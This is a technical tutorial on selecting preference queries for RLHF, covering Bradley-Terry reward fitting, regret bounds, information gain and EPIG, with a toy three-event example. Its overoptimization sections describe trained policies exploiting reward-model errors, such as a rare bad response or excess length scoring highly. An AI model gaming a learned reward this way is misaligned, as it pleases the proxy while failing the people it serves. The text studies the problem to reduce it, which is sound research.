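# Choosing preference queries for the policy that training will produce

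## How comparisons become a reward model and then a policy

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a system when people can recognize good behaviour but cannot write down a formula for it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function that scores each thing the system does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. For many tasks, nobody knows what that function should be. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple formula over the robot's sensor readings will often reward behaviour the person doesn't want. The paper's method is to show a person two short samples of behaviour, ask which is better, fit a reward model to many such answers, and train the system against that model. This is now usually called reinforcement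 learning from human feedback (RLHF), although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses the name for a wider family of methods that also includes learning from ratings, corrections and comments in plain language.

Human answers are scarce. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments on Atari games and simulated robots, contractors took three to five seconds over an average query and worked between 30 minutes and five hours per task. They saw less than 1% of what the system did, so a person or a rule had to choose what to show them. This choice is difficult because the answers change how the system behaves, so a reward model trained on labels of earlier behaviour has to score later behaviour.

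### One round of training

At each step the system is in a state, meaning everything about its situation that affects what happens next, and it takes an action, which leads to a new state. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions, and a segment is a short stretch of one. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

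A policy and an environment together fix a visitation distribution: how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there. This is the object on which most of the later argument turns, because a policy's expected return depends on the policy through nothing else. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a scalar product,

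G(π) = Σ f_π(s) · r(s),

where f_π(s) is the expected (discounted) number of visits to state s under policy π and r(s) is the reward there. Leaving discounting aside, a policy that reaches a state worth 3 on every run and a state worth 10 on one run in five has an expected return of 3 + 2 = 5.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides a round of training into trajectory collection, preference elicitation, reward inference and policy optimization. For example, when a simulated robot is learning to walk, its first policy is random, so the stored trajectories show it twitching on the floor. A selection rule picks pairs of segments from the store, and a person watches each pair as two clips, which were one or two seconds long in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. The person can choose either clip, call them equally good, or say they cannot be compared. A tie counts as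 half a vote for each clip, and incomparable pairs are left out of the data. A neural network, the reward model, then learns to predict the answers. Finally, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the predicted reward, the robot behaves differently, and its new trajectories go into the store.

In practice the phases can overlap. Christiano and colleagues ran acting, labelling and fitting at the same time, so the reward kept changing while the policy trained on it. They preferred policy-gradient algorithms because these cope well with a changing reward. In much of the research, a program answers the queries instead of a person. The program has a true reward function, hidden from the learner, and picks the segment that scores higher. This saves the cost of human labelling and lets researchers measure how much true reward the trained policy loses, which they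 could not do with a person, whose reward function is unknown.

The reward model is fitted to predict answers about pairs in the data, but training then uses it to steer a policy. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this mismatch can produce suboptimal policies, although the next section proves that not every error in the reward model does such damage. A label can also be wasted because the current policy never goes near the behaviour it describes. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem in common selection rules.

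### From answers to rewards

Fitting needs a link between rewards, which are numbers, and answers, which are choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write R(σ) for the sum of the model's predicted rewards over segment σ. The probability that a person prefers σ₁ to σ₂ is then

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp R(σ₁) / [exp R(σ₁) + exp R(σ₂)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(σ₁) − R(σ₂)])).

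Chess ratings work the same way: the difference between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other. To fit the reward model, one minimizes the cross-entropy loss

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) + μ₂ log P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁)],

summed over all labelled pairs, where μ₁ and μ₂ are 1 and 0 if the person chose σ₁, 0 and 1 if the person chose σ₂, and one half each for a tie.

Suppose the reward model currently gives one clip a total of 3 and the other a total of 2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the person picks the higher-scoring clip is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. The pair adds −ln 0.73 = 0.31 to the loss if the person picks that clip, and 1.31 if they pick the other. The expected answer pushes the predicted difference up with a gradient of size 0.27, while the surprising answer pushes it down with one of size 0.73, about 2.7 times as large. Because people occasionally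 make mistakes however unequal the clips are, Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that the person picks uniformly at random, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and keeps every prediction below 0.95.

The prediction depends only on the difference R(σ₁) − R(σ₂). If the two clips had scored 103 and 102, it would still have been 0.73. Adding a constant to the reward of every step changes the totals of equal-length clips equally, so comparing such clips can't distinguish the original reward model from the shifted one. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the learned rewards to mean zero and a fixed spread before training the policy.

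The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a difference from how consistently people prefer one clip to the other. If 73 people in 100 prefer the first clip, the model puts the difference at 1; if 90 in 100 do, at about 2.2. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that a judge who never errs reveals only the order of the alternatives, which is not enough when outcomes are random. For example, knowing that X beats Y and Y beats Z does not settle whether getting Y for certain beats an even chance of X or Z. The paper's result depends heavily on unlimited data and noise of exactly the assumed form, and real answers supply neither.

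Skalse and colleagues also show that, under those idealizations, how much of the reward remains ambiguous depends on what people may compare. If they compare only whole trajectories from the start, the reward is ambiguous up to "potential shaping", which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, for some function Φ that has the same value at every starting state. Along a trajectory these terms cancel except at the start, so every return shifts by the same amount and the ambiguity is harmless for choosing a policy in that environment. If people may compare fragments of any length, including an empty fragment, the reward for every transition that can occur becomes identifiable. The empty fragment has a return of zero, so comparing other fragments with it fixes the zero point that ordinary comparisons leave undetermined.

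### Language models

For a language model, the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a prompt asking who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person comparing them preferred the second answer. Each response is a segment one action long, so the Bradley-Terry formula uses r(x, y), the reward of response y to prompt x, in place of the sum. Many methods treat prompts as independent, so one state does not lead to another. The visitation distribution then gives each prompt-response pair a probability equal to the prompt's frequency times the probability that the policy writes that response to it.

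Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic recipe in three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. When ChatGPT appeared, this was most of what developers did after pretraining. It is now one of several components, along with fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. One-stage methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

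The last step usually includes a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model as it stood after instruction training. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference policy π_ref, and its exact solution has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Because people compare responses to the same prompt, the data cannot reveal any part of the reward that depends on the prompt alone. This doesn't affect the optimized policy, since in the formula that part multiplies every response's weight by the same factor and cancels out. The formula also shows how far optimization can move the policy from the behaviour that people compared. Suppose the reference policy writes two responses equally often, and one scores higher by 1. The optimized policy favours that response by 2.7 to 1 when β = 1, and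 by about 22,000 to 1 when β = 0.1. A response that was too rare to appear in the comparisons can therefore become the usual one if the reward model happens to score it highly.

### The parts of a query method

A query method is a rule for allocating preference labels. It helps to examine each part of the rule separately, because two methods whose scoring formulas share a name can differ in everything else.

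The *target distribution* is the behaviour on which the reward model needs to be accurate. It might be all possible behaviour, the current policy's behaviour, or the final policy's behaviour. Many methods leave it unspecified. A table of query selection strategies in the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues marks only three of 21 entries as accounting for whether the data come from the current policy.

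The *candidate pool* is the set of queries from which the method can choose, so even the best selection rule cannot pick a query that the pool lacks. Lindner and colleagues experiment with several pools: every possible query in a small world, segments from the currently best policy, segments from other policies that might still prove best, and segments from a fixed exploration policy.

The *acquisition score* ranks the candidates. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models, had each predict the answers for many random pairs, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Scores may also account for how hard a question is for a person to answer, or how much it repeats earlier ones.

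The *weighting of labels* is how much each answer counts when the reward model is fitted. Answers have equal weight by default, but a method could give ten times the weight to an answer about behaviour that the later policy will show ten times as often.

*Timing* covers when people answer and how many queries go out at once. In Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, pool-based selection means choosing from pairs that already exist, and batch selection means choosing several pairs together so that annotators can work in parallel. The answers to some queries in a batch can't be used to choose the others. In their larger experiments, Lindner and colleagues spread the queries over training but asked more of them early, when the policy was furthest from its final form.

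### A small example: A, B and C

Real training runs are too complicated to show clearly what a score does, so the next sections use the following toy problem. It is similar to, but smaller than, a gridworld in the paper by Lindner and colleagues.

Three events, A, B and C, can happen, and the learner does not know what any of them is worth. Beforehand their rewards r_A, r_B and r_C are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variances 4, 1 and 1. In other words, A is probably worth something between −4 and 4, and B and C something between −2 and 2. Two policies could turn out best. Both pass through A; one then reaches B, the other C. Their returns are

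r_A + r_B and r_A + r_C.

Only two queries are available. One is "A against nothing", where "nothing" is an empty segment with a reward of zero. The other is "B against C". An answer is a noisy reading of the reward difference, with normally distributed noise ε of mean 0 and variance 1:

A against nothing: y = r_A + ε

B against C: y = r_B − r_C + ε.

Treating an answer as a number is a simplification, since a person only picks one of two items. Lindner and colleagues justify it by letting d be the reward difference and supposing that the person picks the first item with probability (1 + d)/2. If that answer scores +1 and the opposite answer scores −1, the average score is d and its variance is 1 − d², which never exceeds 1. The argument needs d to lie between −1 and 1, and in this example d will often fall outside that range. The simplification makes the arithmetic exact, because the beliefs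 about the rewards stay normal after any answer and a line or two of algebra gives their new variances.

The learner must choose which query to make first, because it may not get another. Event A has the least certain reward and contributes to the returns of both policies. Events B and C have more certain rewards, and each contributes to the return of only one policy.

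## Which reward errors harm the trained policy

A reward model fitted to a few thousand answers will be wrong about much behaviour, but many of its mistakes do no harm. We can find the harmful ones by comparing the true return of the best possible policy with that of the policy that training against the learned reward produces. The difference is the regret.

### A bound on regret

Write r for the true reward, r̂ for the learned reward and e(s) = r̂(s) − r(s) for the error at state s. Let π* be the policy with the highest true return, and let π̂ be the trained policy. Assume for now that training succeeds completely, so that π̂ has the highest learned return. The true return is G(π) = Σ f_π(s) · r(s), as in the previous section, and Ĝ(π) is the same sum with r̂ in place of r. Adding and subtracting both policies' learned returns splits the regret into three parts:

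G(π*) − G(π̂) = [G(π*) − Ĝ(π*)] + [Ĝ(π*) − Ĝ(π̂)] + [Ĝ(π̂) − G(π̂)].

The first bracket compares two scores of the same policy, so it equals −Σ f_π*(s) · e(s). For the same reason, the last bracket equals Σ f_π̂(s) · e(s). The middle bracket is zero or negative, because no policy has a higher learned return than π̂. Dropping it leaves

regret ≤ Σ [f_π̂(s) − f_π*(s)] · e(s).

A reward error harms the trained policy if it overrates a state that the policy visits more often than the best policy does, or underrates a state that the policy visits less often.

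In the example with events A, B and C, suppose the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0.5, so the best policy goes through A to B. The learned rewards are −3, 0.4 and 0.7, so training produces the policy that goes through A to C, with a regret of 0.5. The errors are −5, −0.6 and +0.2. Both policies pass through A, so the error at A, the largest, cancels, and the bound is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The bound exceeds the regret by 0.3, which is the difference between the learned rewards of C and B and the size of the bracket that was dropped.

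Training rarely reaches the highest learned return. If π̂ falls short of it by some amount, the bound grows by at most that amount. A KL penalty doesn't change the bound, provided that regret and "best" both take the penalty into account. Each policy's penalty is the same under the true reward as under the learned one, so the penalties cancel.

### What the bound means for labels

Because shared errors cancel, a label that corrects one does not reduce regret. For language models, an error in the reward for a particular response matters only to the extent that the two policies assign that response different probabilities.

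The bound also includes the reward model's error on the best policy's behaviour, which is easy to overlook when worrying that a trained policy will exploit the reward model. Suppose the learner knows the rewards of A and C exactly but underrates B, so the trained policy goes to C. No number of labels on that policy's own behaviour will correct the mistake, because correcting it requires a query about B.

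A deliberately biased reward model can remove one of the bound's two terms. If r̂ is pessimistic, meaning that it never exceeds r, the trained policy's term is zero or negative, and regret is at most Σ f_π*(s) · [r(s) − r̂(s)]. Labels then need to cover only the best policy's behaviour. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarizes a 2023 theorem of this kind by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, showing that training on the ordinary fitted reward can fail where training on a pessimistic one succeeds, if the data have suitable coverage. An optimistic reward model, one that never falls below r, leaves only the trained policy's term, and the learner can at least observe that policy once it exists.

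However, both distributions are unknown when someone chooses a query. The best policy depends on the true reward, which the labels are meant to reveal, and the trained policy depends on future answers, including the answer to this query. Every query method that aims for low regret therefore needs a stand-in for the two distributions, such as the current policy or a set of policies that might still turn out best.

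### The bound for linear rewards

The bound becomes easier to compute if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s) = θ*ᵀφ(s), where φ(s) is a list of d numbers describing the state and θ* holds the unknown weights. The features could be a simulated robot's speed and height, for example. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write φ(π) for the total features that policy π collects on average, so its return is θ*ᵀφ(π). With θ̂ for the fitted weights, the bound is

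regret ≤ (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ(φ(π̂) − φ(π*)).

Each comparison of two trajectories contributes a vector x, the difference between their total features. These vectors add up to a design matrix V = λI + Σ xxᵀ, where λ is a small positive constant and I the identity matrix. V is large in directions that the comparisons have tested often. Writing ‖v‖_M for √(vᵀMv), the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

regret ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_V · ‖φ(π̂) − φ(π*)‖_V⁻¹.

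The first factor measures how wrong the reward weights are. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) proves that, with high probability, this factor stays below a bound that grows only slowly with the number of labels. The second factor is the feature difference between the two policies, weighted by the uncertainty that remains after labeling. It is small if earlier comparisons tested the directions in which the policies differ.

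In the toy problem, the two policies differ by the vector (0, 1, −1). With λ = 1 and no labels, the second factor is √2, or 1.41. Answers to "A against nothing" leave it at 1.41, no matter how many are collected. One answer to "B against C" reduces it to 0.82, and ten reduce it to 0.31. Optimal design, covered later, largely consists of choosing comparisons that shrink this factor.

The radius includes a factor of √κ, where κ is the reciprocal of the smallest slope that the Bradley-Terry curve can have over the possible reward differences. κ is 4 if the two items can never differ in reward, and about 150 if they can differ by 5. It grows because people almost always choose the item with the much higher reward, so their answers reveal little about the exact difference. V gives these lopsided comparisons the same weight as close ones, and κ corrects for the worst case.

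Language models fit this framework only loosely. As Liu, Shi and Sun explain, a reward model usually consists of a linear layer on top of a Transformer, whose final representation of the prompt and response serves as φ. For LLaMA 7B, φ has 4,096 dimensions. But training normally adjusts the Transformer too, so φ changes, while the bound assumes it is fixed.

### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

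Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons it ranks correctly. If those comparisons come from the same source as the training data, accuracy weights errors by the old policy's behaviour, whereas regret weights them by the behaviour of π̂ and π*.

A reward model with a small average error can still do great harm to the trained policy. Suppose a language model writes one bad response once in 10,000 times. Its true reward is −5, but the reward model gives it +10. All other responses are worth about 0, and the reward model scores them correctly. The average error over the model's responses is 15/10,000, or 0.0015, and the bad response appears in only about one held-out pair in 5,000. If we optimize the model against this reward with a KL penalty of strength β = 1, the exact solution multiplies the bad response's weight relative to the other responses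 by e¹⁰, about 22,000. The optimized policy then writes it 69% of the time, and the average true reward falls from about 0 to −3.4. A training set of 2,000 comparisons would probably not have revealed the error, since the chance that none of its 4,000 responses is the bad one is about 67%.

Low average error guarantees low regret only if the later policies stay close to the data. If D(s) is the training distribution, a policy's average error is at most the training error times the largest value of f_π(s)/D(s), which is about 6,900 in the example. Low error at *every* state would also guarantee low regret, but a finite sample of comparisons can't establish that without further assumptions.

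Accuracy can also mislead when it is perfect, because a reward model can rank every pair correctly and yet give nearly equal scores to all the responses that the policy is likely to write. The training gradient is then close to zero. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study the assumption that training reaches the highest learned return. They prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance of the learned reward to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times as long.

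They also compare a perfectly accurate reward model with one whose accuracy, over all pairs of n possible responses, is at most 2/n. For some such pairs of models, the accurate one is arbitrarily slower at raising the true reward. This is possible because a model with an accuracy of 2/n can still rank one excellent response above all others, even if it orders every remaining pair wrongly. In their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, a learned reward with higher variance sometimes gave better results than the true reward.

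*RewardBench 2* (2025) presents a benchmark for reward models and tests whether its scores predict the quality of the trained policy. Low scores roughly predicted poor policies, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. Policies were significantly worse when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used to train the policy, as expected from the regret bound. They were worse still when the reward model started from a different language model than the policy did, which the bound alone does not predict. One possible reason, given by Razin and colleagues, is that a reward model that separates one policy's likely responses well may barely separate another's.

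### Overoptimization

The best-known measurements of reward error under optimization are now four years old. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized against the smaller models in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Gold reward first rose and then fell, while the learned reward went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward followed

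best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d),

where a and b depend on the reward model and its data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b. They had chosen its form from runs with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted runs with n up to 60,000.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the learned reward could not have caused the fall. If the learned reward were the gold reward plus such noise, picking higher learned scores would always raise the expected gold score, though by less than the learned score rose. If the noise and the gold reward had equal variance, each extra point of learned reward would bring half a point of gold reward on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the training data. In their example, longer answers are always better in the data, so the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has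 stopped helping.

More labels delayed the fall, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Training four times on the same labels did not help, while four times as many labels helped substantially. In support of ordinary validation, reward models with equal held-out loss seemed about equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and amount of data, although Gao and colleagues call this evidence weak. These reward models were trained and tested on data from the same policy, so held-out loss may help in choosing between such models, but it does not show how far it is safe to optimize against any of them.

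*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train no separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to those in the dataset. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than its rise and fall.

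Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues propose one, in which the achievable gain in true reward from M comparisons and a KL budget of K grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. They model each response's reward as an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others, so at best the policy picks the highest-reward response among those compared. The expected maximum of many normal draws rises very slowly with the number of draws. If every response is a possible answer to every prompt, the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2M)), which increases from 3.8σ to 5.2σ as M goes from 600 to 300,000.

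They tested the rule over that same range, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters and noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M explained 99.0%, though for larger reward models the difference was statistically significant. The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. But the theory assumes that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about the rewards or the later prompts, so the slow growth describes untargeted labelling. The paper leaves adaptive collection to future work.

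### When no reward fits all the answers

The errors described so far come from missing information, which more labels of the right kind would supply. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that even with unlimited labels, a fitted reward can depend on the policy that generated the comparisons.

They consider the Bradley-Terry reward that fits best when both responses in each pair come from a policy π. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each response's reward is zero. It follows that, for every response y that π can write, the fitted model gives the correct probability that y beats a random response from π, though it may get individual pairs wrong. If the true preferences do not have the Bradley-Terry form, the fitted reward differences depend on π, even among policies with the same set of possible responses, because π determines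 how often each response is compared with each of the others.

Such preferences can arise without anyone being inconsistent. Suppose three people rank three responses as follows:

- first person: Z, X, Y
- second person: Y, Z, X
- third person: X, Y, Z

Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No set of rewards can reproduce that cycle. If π writes each response equally often, each response wins half its comparisons and all the rewards are equal. If π writes Z 80% of the time and the others 10% each, Y wins 62% of its comparisons, Z 50% and X 38%. Y then has the highest reward, and a policy trained on these rewards will favour Y. But if the next comparisons come from a policy that writes Y 80% of the time, X has the highest reward. More labels from either policy would only make that policy's ranking more certain.

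Munos and colleagues suggest learning a preference model, which takes both responses as input and directly predicts which one is preferred. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, its predictions do not depend on how the pairs were sampled. They acknowledge that with finite data the predictions will still be better where there are more labels.

### Too few labels or the wrong kind of model

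Scarcity and misspecification both make the reward model wrong about the later policy's behaviour, but they need different remedies. Scarcity means that a region has too few labels. Misspecification means that the reward model cannot fit every region at once, because either the preferences are cyclic, as above, or the model is too simple.

Suppose a reward model can only multiply the length of a response by a fixed number, and people value 200-word responses one unit of reward above both 100-word and 300-word responses. Comparisons of 100 with 200 words imply a slope of +1 per hundred words, while comparisons of 200 with 300 imply −1. If 90% of the labels compare 100 with 200 words, the best-fitting slope is +0.78, and training will push responses past 200 words. Even with a million labels, 100,000 of which compare 200 with 300 words, the slope stays at +0.78 because the other 900,000 outweigh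 them.

When the only problem is a scarcity of labels, labels from elsewhere are at worst useless, and reweighting the existing labels cannot supply the missing information. Here, labels from elsewhere do harm, and reweighting could help even without new queries. A more flexible reward model would solve the length problem, but no model that assigns a single reward to each response would resolve the disagreement among the three people.

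The experiments on overoptimization do not clearly separate errors caused by too few labels from errors caused by a model that cannot fit every region at once. The gold model of Gao and colleagues gave every response a single score, which rules out cyclic preferences, but the reward models trained on its labels were smaller, and both more data and more parameters improved the results. A more direct test is to add labels in the region that the later policy visits and measure the error both there and elsewhere. If the error falls there and does not rise elsewhere, the region had too few labels. If it rises elsewhere even with plentiful data, the model is fitting one region at the expense of another. Measures of uncertainty can miss this second problem because they can be low even when the model fits poorly. In the length model, for example, all plausible slopes are close to +0.78 after a million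 labels.

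## Choosing queries by information gain

Information gain ranks queries by how much uncertainty each answer is expected to remove. To calculate it, the learner needs a belief, which assigns a probability to each reward function that could be the true one, rather than a single fitted reward model. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed information gain in 1956 as a way to value experiments. The results depend heavily on which uncertainty a method targets. Most methods target uncertainty about the whole reward function, though much of that uncertainty may not affect the policy.

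### Two forms of the same score

Entropy measures uncertainty. For an answer y it is

H(y) = −Σ P(y) ln P(y),

in units called nats. A 50:50 answer has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats (one bit). A 90:10 answer has 0.33 nats, and an answer that the learner can predict with certainty has none. A normally distributed quantity with variance v has an entropy of ½ ln(2πe·v), so dividing its variance by five lowers its entropy by ½ ln 5.

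Write θ for the reward parameters and Q for a query. The expected information gain is the entropy of θ before the answer minus its expected entropy afterwards:

I(θ; y | Q) = H(θ) − E_y[H(θ | y, Q)].

Computing this directly means updating the belief for every possible answer to every candidate query. But the gain also equals H(θ) + H(y) − H(θ, y), which treats θ and y alike, so we can swap them:

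I(θ; y | Q) = H(y | Q) − E_θ[H(y | θ, Q)].

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the true reward, because people answer noisily. A query therefore scores well if the learner can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently. In machine learning, this score is often called BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement.

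### Volume removal and its flaw

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, chose queries about simulated driving by volume removal, a rule that leaves out the second term. After each answer, the probability of every reward function is multiplied by the probability that function gave to the answer. The total then falls below 1, and the rule picks the query with the largest expected fall. Their method converged faster than both non-active methods and methods that do not construct their own queries.

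*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that showing the person the same trajectory twice is the best possible query under this rule. Let p be the probability, averaged over the learner's belief, that the person picks the first option in a pair. The expected volume removed is 2p(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½, regardless of why the odds are even. The table compares three queries, all with p = ½.

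| Probability of choosing the first option, under the plausible reward functions | Volume removal | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% under all of them | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% under half, 10% under the other half | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 100% under half, 0% under the other half | 0.50 | 0.69 |

They argue that volume removal had worked in practice because the search over trajectories usually stopped at a local optimum before reaching the trivial query. Even then, the questions could be hard to answer. Suppose a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible. Volume removal may ask a person to compare 4.9 with 5.1, which splits the possibilities in half, but nobody can tell those speeds apart. A question comparing 3 with 7 also splits them at 5 and is much easier to answer.

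Their replacement is information gain, estimated from M reward functions drawn from the belief:

score(Q) = (1/M) Σ_y Σ_θ P(y | Q, θ) · ln[P(y | Q, θ) / P̄(y | Q)],

where P̄ is the average of P over the M draws. This costs about as much to compute as volume removal, and identical trajectories score zero, the minimum. Choosing one query at a time is also nearly optimal in a limited sense. With a finite pool and no sampling error, about three times as many greedy queries gather at least 95% of the information in the best possible sequence. If each query has a cost in the same units, the learner can subtract it from the score and stop when no candidate has a positive balance.

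*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared the two rules with simulated users in four environments and with people in three, one of which used a physical robot. Each participant answered 15 queries from each rule. Information gain led to faster learning in every case, and to fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

### Rewards that are not linear

These methods assumed linear rewards. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) dropped that assumption and represented beliefs about the reward with a Gaussian process. Under a Gaussian process, the rewards of any set of trajectories are jointly normal, and similar trajectories have correlated rewards. The information gain from comparing two trajectories then depends on the mean and variance of the difference between their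 rewards, and a formula closely approximates this gain.

Ten people used the method to teach a robot a variant of mini-golf with eight targets whose values only the person knew. After 15 queries, the learned reward predicted 74% of a person's other answers, compared with 62% for random queries. People rated the resulting shots 6.9 out of 9 on average, compared with 5.1 for random queries. A linear reward with actively chosen queries predicted only 62% of answers, and its shots had an average rating of 3.4, because a linear reward cannot be highest for a target in the middle of the range.

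The simulations in the same paper show how much the comparison between active and random queries depends on the target distribution. Most trajectories in the candidate pool were uneventful, such as a car edging back and forth, so the test set was deliberately chosen to be varied. The paper warns that on a test set resembling the pool, random queries could look as good as active ones, or better.

They also found that queries chosen by information gain often compare two trajectories already known to be poor, which is a drawback for anyone who only wants the best trajectory. Maximizing information about which trajectory is best would avoid this, but it took too much computation. They instead forced one option in each query to be the trajectory with the highest expected reward. In a simulated swimming task, this gave the lowest regret throughout 200 queries. In the driving task, it was ahead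 at first, but unrestricted information gain eventually did better, probably because the restricted rule could neglect a region whose reward had been underestimated. The restriction also cut the time to choose a query from about 83 seconds to 0.12.

### What information gain selects in the example

In the example with events A, B and C, an answer to "A against nothing" is r_A plus noise, with a total variance of 4 + 1 = 5, of which the noise contributes 1. An answer to "B against C" has a variance of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and again the noise contributes 1. The gains are therefore

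A against nothing: ½ ln 5 = 0.80 nats

B against C: ½ ln 3 = 0.55 nats.

The first form of the score gives the same result. The answer about A cuts the variance of r_A from 4 to 0.8, a factor of five. The answer about B and C cuts the variance of r_B − r_C from 2 to 2/3, a factor of three.

Information gain therefore selects the question about A. Both policies pass through A, so the answer cannot change the choice of policy. Without an answer, picking either policy loses 0.56 of true return on average. Knowing more about A leaves that loss unchanged, whereas one answer to "B against C" would reduce it to 0.10.

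These gains require numerical answers, because a choice between two items gives at most 0.69 nats. If the person only reports whether the noisy difference is positive, the gains fall to about 0.37 and 0.28, in the same order. For normal beliefs and linear rewards, the rule is the same as D-optimality, a classical criterion.

A second query would correct the mistake. With r_A's variance down to 0.8, asking about A again would gain only 0.29 nats, so the second query would be "B against C". But if both policies passed through 100 independent events like A, each with its own query, choosing by information gain would select all 100 of those queries before "B against C".

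### Scoring a query by its effect on other answers

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) give an extreme version of this problem in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*. They use a Gaussian process to predict a function's values at points between 0 and 1, but place the labels at M, 2M and so on up to M². As M grows, the information the labels give about the whole function grows without limit, while the information they give about its values between 0 and 1 shrinks to zero.

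Their alternative, expected predictive information gain (EPIG), starts from a target distribution. For preference learning, that is a distribution over the comparisons whose answers we want to predict. Let Q* be a comparison drawn from it and y* its answer. Then

EPIG(Q) = E_Q*[H(y* | Q*) − E_y[H(y* | Q*, y, Q)]],

the expected fall in uncertainty about the answer to a random target comparison. It is also the average information that y and y* carry about each other.

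To estimate it, draw K reward models from the belief and M target comparisons. For each target, compute the joint probability of the two answers,

P̂(y, y*) = (1/K) Σ_k P(y | Q, θ_k) · P(y* | Q*, θ_k),

and from it the separate probabilities P̂(y) and P̂(y*). The score is the average over targets of

Σ_y Σ_y* P̂(y, y*) · ln[P̂(y, y*) / (P̂(y) · P̂(y*))].

Suppose two equally likely reward models give probabilities of 90% and 10% for the first option of the candidate query. If they also give 90% and 10% for the target, the score is 0.22 nats. If they both give 70% for the target, the score is zero, because learning which model is right would not change the prediction for the target. The estimate takes on the order of M × K operations per candidate, compared with K for ordinary information gain when the answers are choices.

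In the example, suppose the target comparison is between the two policies' trajectories. The reward of A cancels, so y* = r_B − r_C + ε*, where ε* is fresh noise. The answer about A is independent of y*, so its EPIG is zero. The answer to "B against C" has a covariance of 2 with y*, and both have a variance of 3, so its EPIG is ½ ln[9/(9 − 4)] = 0.29 nats. Maximizing EPIG therefore selects the useful question. A related score, covered later, measures information about the difference in the policies' returns without the noise in y*.

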